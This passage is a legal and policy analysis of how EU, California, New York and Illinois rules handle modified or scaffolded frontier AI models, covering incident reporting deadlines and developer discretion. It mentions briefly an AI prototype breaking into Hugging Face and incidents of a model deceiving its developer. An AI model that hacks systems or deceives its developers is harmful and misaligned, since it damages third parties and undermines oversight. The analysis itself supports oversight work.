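Under the Commission's guidelines, a business that fine-tunes another company's model becomes the legal provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model (Slaughter and May, *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*).

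Very few businesses that modify a model will use more than a third of the computation that trained it, the threshold for becoming a provider. If the original model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, a modifier would need more than 10²⁶, ten times the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. If the model has systemic risk and the modifier doesn't know the original figure, it can use a third of 10²⁵ operations as the threshold instead, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A modifier that becomes a provider is responsible only for its modification.

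The threshold protects small businesses from assessing a whole model just because they adapted it to their own documents. But it is based on the compute used for a modification, which is a poor guide to the modification's effect. Toolformer's large gains, for instance, came from further training that used about 0.1% of the original compute.

A scaffold requires no training, so it adds nothing towards the computing threshold, however much it improves performance. The threshold is only indicative and the guidelines are not legally binding, so the Commission could still decide that a fine-tune that used little computing power had changed a model significantly. A scaffold is harder to bring under the rule because it leaves the model itself unchanged. Someone who sells a product built on a scaffold may have duties under the Act's separate rules for AI systems. But those duties depend on what the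 product is for, and the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems don't apply until 2 December 2027, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026).

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that any later training by the original developer is part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer therefore remains responsible for assessing the model's risks, including those that other people's scaffolds create.

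### California's SB 53

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of any outside evaluators. The law's full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its published framework how it decides whether a model meets that description.

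The developer also chooses the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must follow the framework it publishes. A violation can cost up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

A different rule covers models that a company uses internally, including before release. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. A prototype like the one that broke into Hugging Face could come under this rule even if its developer never intended to release it. However, the rule requires a summary of assessments the developer has made and doesn't specify any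 tests.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, so the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law protects employees responsible for handling safety risks when they report certain dangers or violations to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. It doesn't include external evaluators such as METR among those recipients.

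*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 as a first step. It argues that early rules could lock in bad policy because AI changes so fast, but that waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence, which governments can use to check companies' claims and write better rules later.

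Singer and colleagues think much depends on how California implements the law. The state still has to settle how detailed the frameworks should be, which companies the law should cover, and how officials should sort incident reports. It also needs more capacity to evaluate models. Detail matters particularly for retesting, because if a company commits only to retest a model "as appropriate", the attorney general will struggle to prove that it broke that commitment.

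### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it closer to California's SB 53. The amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That power could eventually matter more than the act's similarities to SB 53, because officials might be able to specify, without a new law, when a developer has to reassess a model. IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance, points out that members of the public can't sue under the act, so its effect depends on the state's willingness to enforce it.

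Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026, becoming the first state to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits would partly fill the gap that Americans for Responsible Innovation found in SB 53. But the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, which is different from testing the model again.

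### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The deadline for a first report depends on the place and the kind of harm.

| Rule | What happened | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights | 15 days |
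| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

Pozza, Scott and White report the New York deadline in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under the EU Code, the company must also send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

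The Code's deadlines run from the day the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. If an attack shuts down a power station on 1 March, and investigators tell the developer on 20 March that the attackers used its model, the two-day deadline expires on 22 March. A company that monitors its model poorly may learn of the model's involvement later and so have to report later.

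The rules also define incidents differently. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably be a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU Code. Under SB 53, the developer would have to report it only if it injured someone, caused catastrophic harm, or involved the model deceiving its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that only exposed data might meet none of these conditions.

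Yicai reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post. That was in July, shortly before the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

### Attempts to override state law

The federal government has tried since December 2025 to limit state laws on AI, but Congress had not passed a statute to do so by late November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes three main attempts. An executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In March, the White House proposed that Congress adopt a single, light national standard. In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal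 law already overrides some state AI laws where they conflict with it.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the trade commission has the power to cancel state laws. In May, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law before any court had ruled on a direct challenge to the act. The dispute still affected state policy, though it is unclear how much the lawsuits influenced Colorado's decision.

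Congress could settle the question. In June, a bipartisan draft from two representatives proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. On 19 November, one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, called for a version that would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. It is unclear who would decide which laws are more protective.

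### How OpenAI turns the duties into a process

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the framework that California's SB 53 requires and a public summary of the one the EU Code requires. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the Code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes.

All reports of possible incidents go through the same internal plan, whether they come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff decide whether a report describes a safety incident, grade its severity and alert the responsible teams. They then contain the problem, look for its cause, and check which laws require them to report the incident and by when. Using one plan avoids a separate investigation for each government, but staff have to meet the shortest deadline that applies.

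OpenAI reviews the whole framework at least every 12 months and publishes any material update, with its reasons, within 30 days. It considers some risks better suited to monitoring than to testing. For example, it has no settled method for measuring whether a model could help manipulate large numbers of people, and it expects to deal with that risk mainly by watching for influence campaigns after release.

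Some of OpenAI's published commitments are weaker than the Code's. Companies that sign the Code agree to run lighter tests at trigger points throughout a model's life, while OpenAI says it "may from time to time" do so. The Code allows a company to skip a six-month update if the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and access to tools and other resources have not changed. OpenAI's version mentions only capabilities, and allows a skip if they have not "materially" changed. The AI Office receives OpenAI's full framework, which may be stricter than the public summary.

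### A test case: a better scaffold for an unchanged model

Suppose a company releases a model in the EU and the United States on 1 September 2026. In the company's own tests, the model completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and the company treats 60% as the danger level. On 15 January 2027, outside programmers publish a free scaffold that lets the same model complete 70% of the tasks. The company has changed nothing, and nobody has yet used the scaffold to cause harm.

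The binding text of the AI Act does not clearly require a new test. The company has to keep assessing and reducing the model's risks, so it would struggle to justify ignoring a widely known scaffold. But it could try to meet that duty by strengthening its filters instead of retesting the model's ability.

A company that has signed the Code has a much clearer duty. Its monitoring should look for information about the model's abilities, and a popular scaffold in a public software repository would be hard to miss. The company accepted the risk because the model scored below 60%, and that reason no longer holds. It therefore has to update its Model Report and carry out a full risk assessment, with a new hacking test because the scaffold has made the old result misleading.

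The deadline is less clear. Because the company didn't make the change itself, it only has to act within a reasonable time. The six-month update is due by 1 March 2027, about six weeks after the scaffold appears, but only if the model is still among the company's most capable. If the company has meanwhile released a stronger model, the older one may have no fixed deadline.

A smaller improvement might not require a new assessment. If the scaffold had raised the score to 50%, the model would still be below the danger level. The Code requires a safety margin that allows for later gains in ability, so the company could argue that it had already allowed for this one. It would still need some evidence that the score was 50%, but a lighter test could provide that.

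California's SB 53 would require the company to retest the model only if the company's own framework said so. The company has not released a new or substantially modified model, so it doesn't have to publish another transparency report. The rule on internal use would apply only if the company's own staff used the model, and even then it requires a summary of assessments, not a new assessment. The company would have to file an incident report only after serious harm.

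California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves another gap, because it covers cyberattacks only when a model carries them out without meaningful human supervision. If a scaffold works best with a skilled hacker guiding the model, even a very damaging attack might fall outside the definition. The EU Code, by contrast, covers models that make large attacks easier for people to carry out.

New York's law will be in force when the scaffold is released, but it is close to California's and would probably lead to the same result unless officials write a stricter rule. Illinois's audits won't start until 2028, after the release. An auditor could then check whether a company had retested only if the company had promised to.

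None of these rules would make the programmers responsible as the model's provider, because they used no training compute and didn't change the weights. They may not have the access needed to test the model without its safeguards.

The Commission could test the model under its new powers, and so could an external evaluator with access under the Code. Either could find the problem before the company did, but neither has to look for it, and the company chooses which evaluators get access.

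### What developers still decide

The answer in this case depends heavily on the company's initial judgements. The company decides whether the news about the scaffold gives it "reasonable grounds" for a new assessment, which trigger points to use for lighter tests, and how much risk is acceptable. In California, it also decides which modifications are substantial. Some discretion is necessary, because lawmakers can't list every future tool or training method, and requiring a full test after every new scaffold would leave testers little time for other work.

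A company's discretion is harder to justify when nobody outside can check how the company used it. According to Uuk, three organisations, along with members of the European Parliament and researchers, warned EU leaders in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. When the Code's lead drafters published it, they similarly called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit.

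SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise little. A company that commits to retesting a model within 30 days of the release of any public scaffold that raises the model's score by 10 points breaks the law if it misses the deadline, while one that commits only to testing "as appropriate" takes almost no legal risk. The Code partly corrects this by requiring companies to describe and justify their trigger points to the AI Office, which can ask why a company tests when it develops new tools but not when outsiders publish them.
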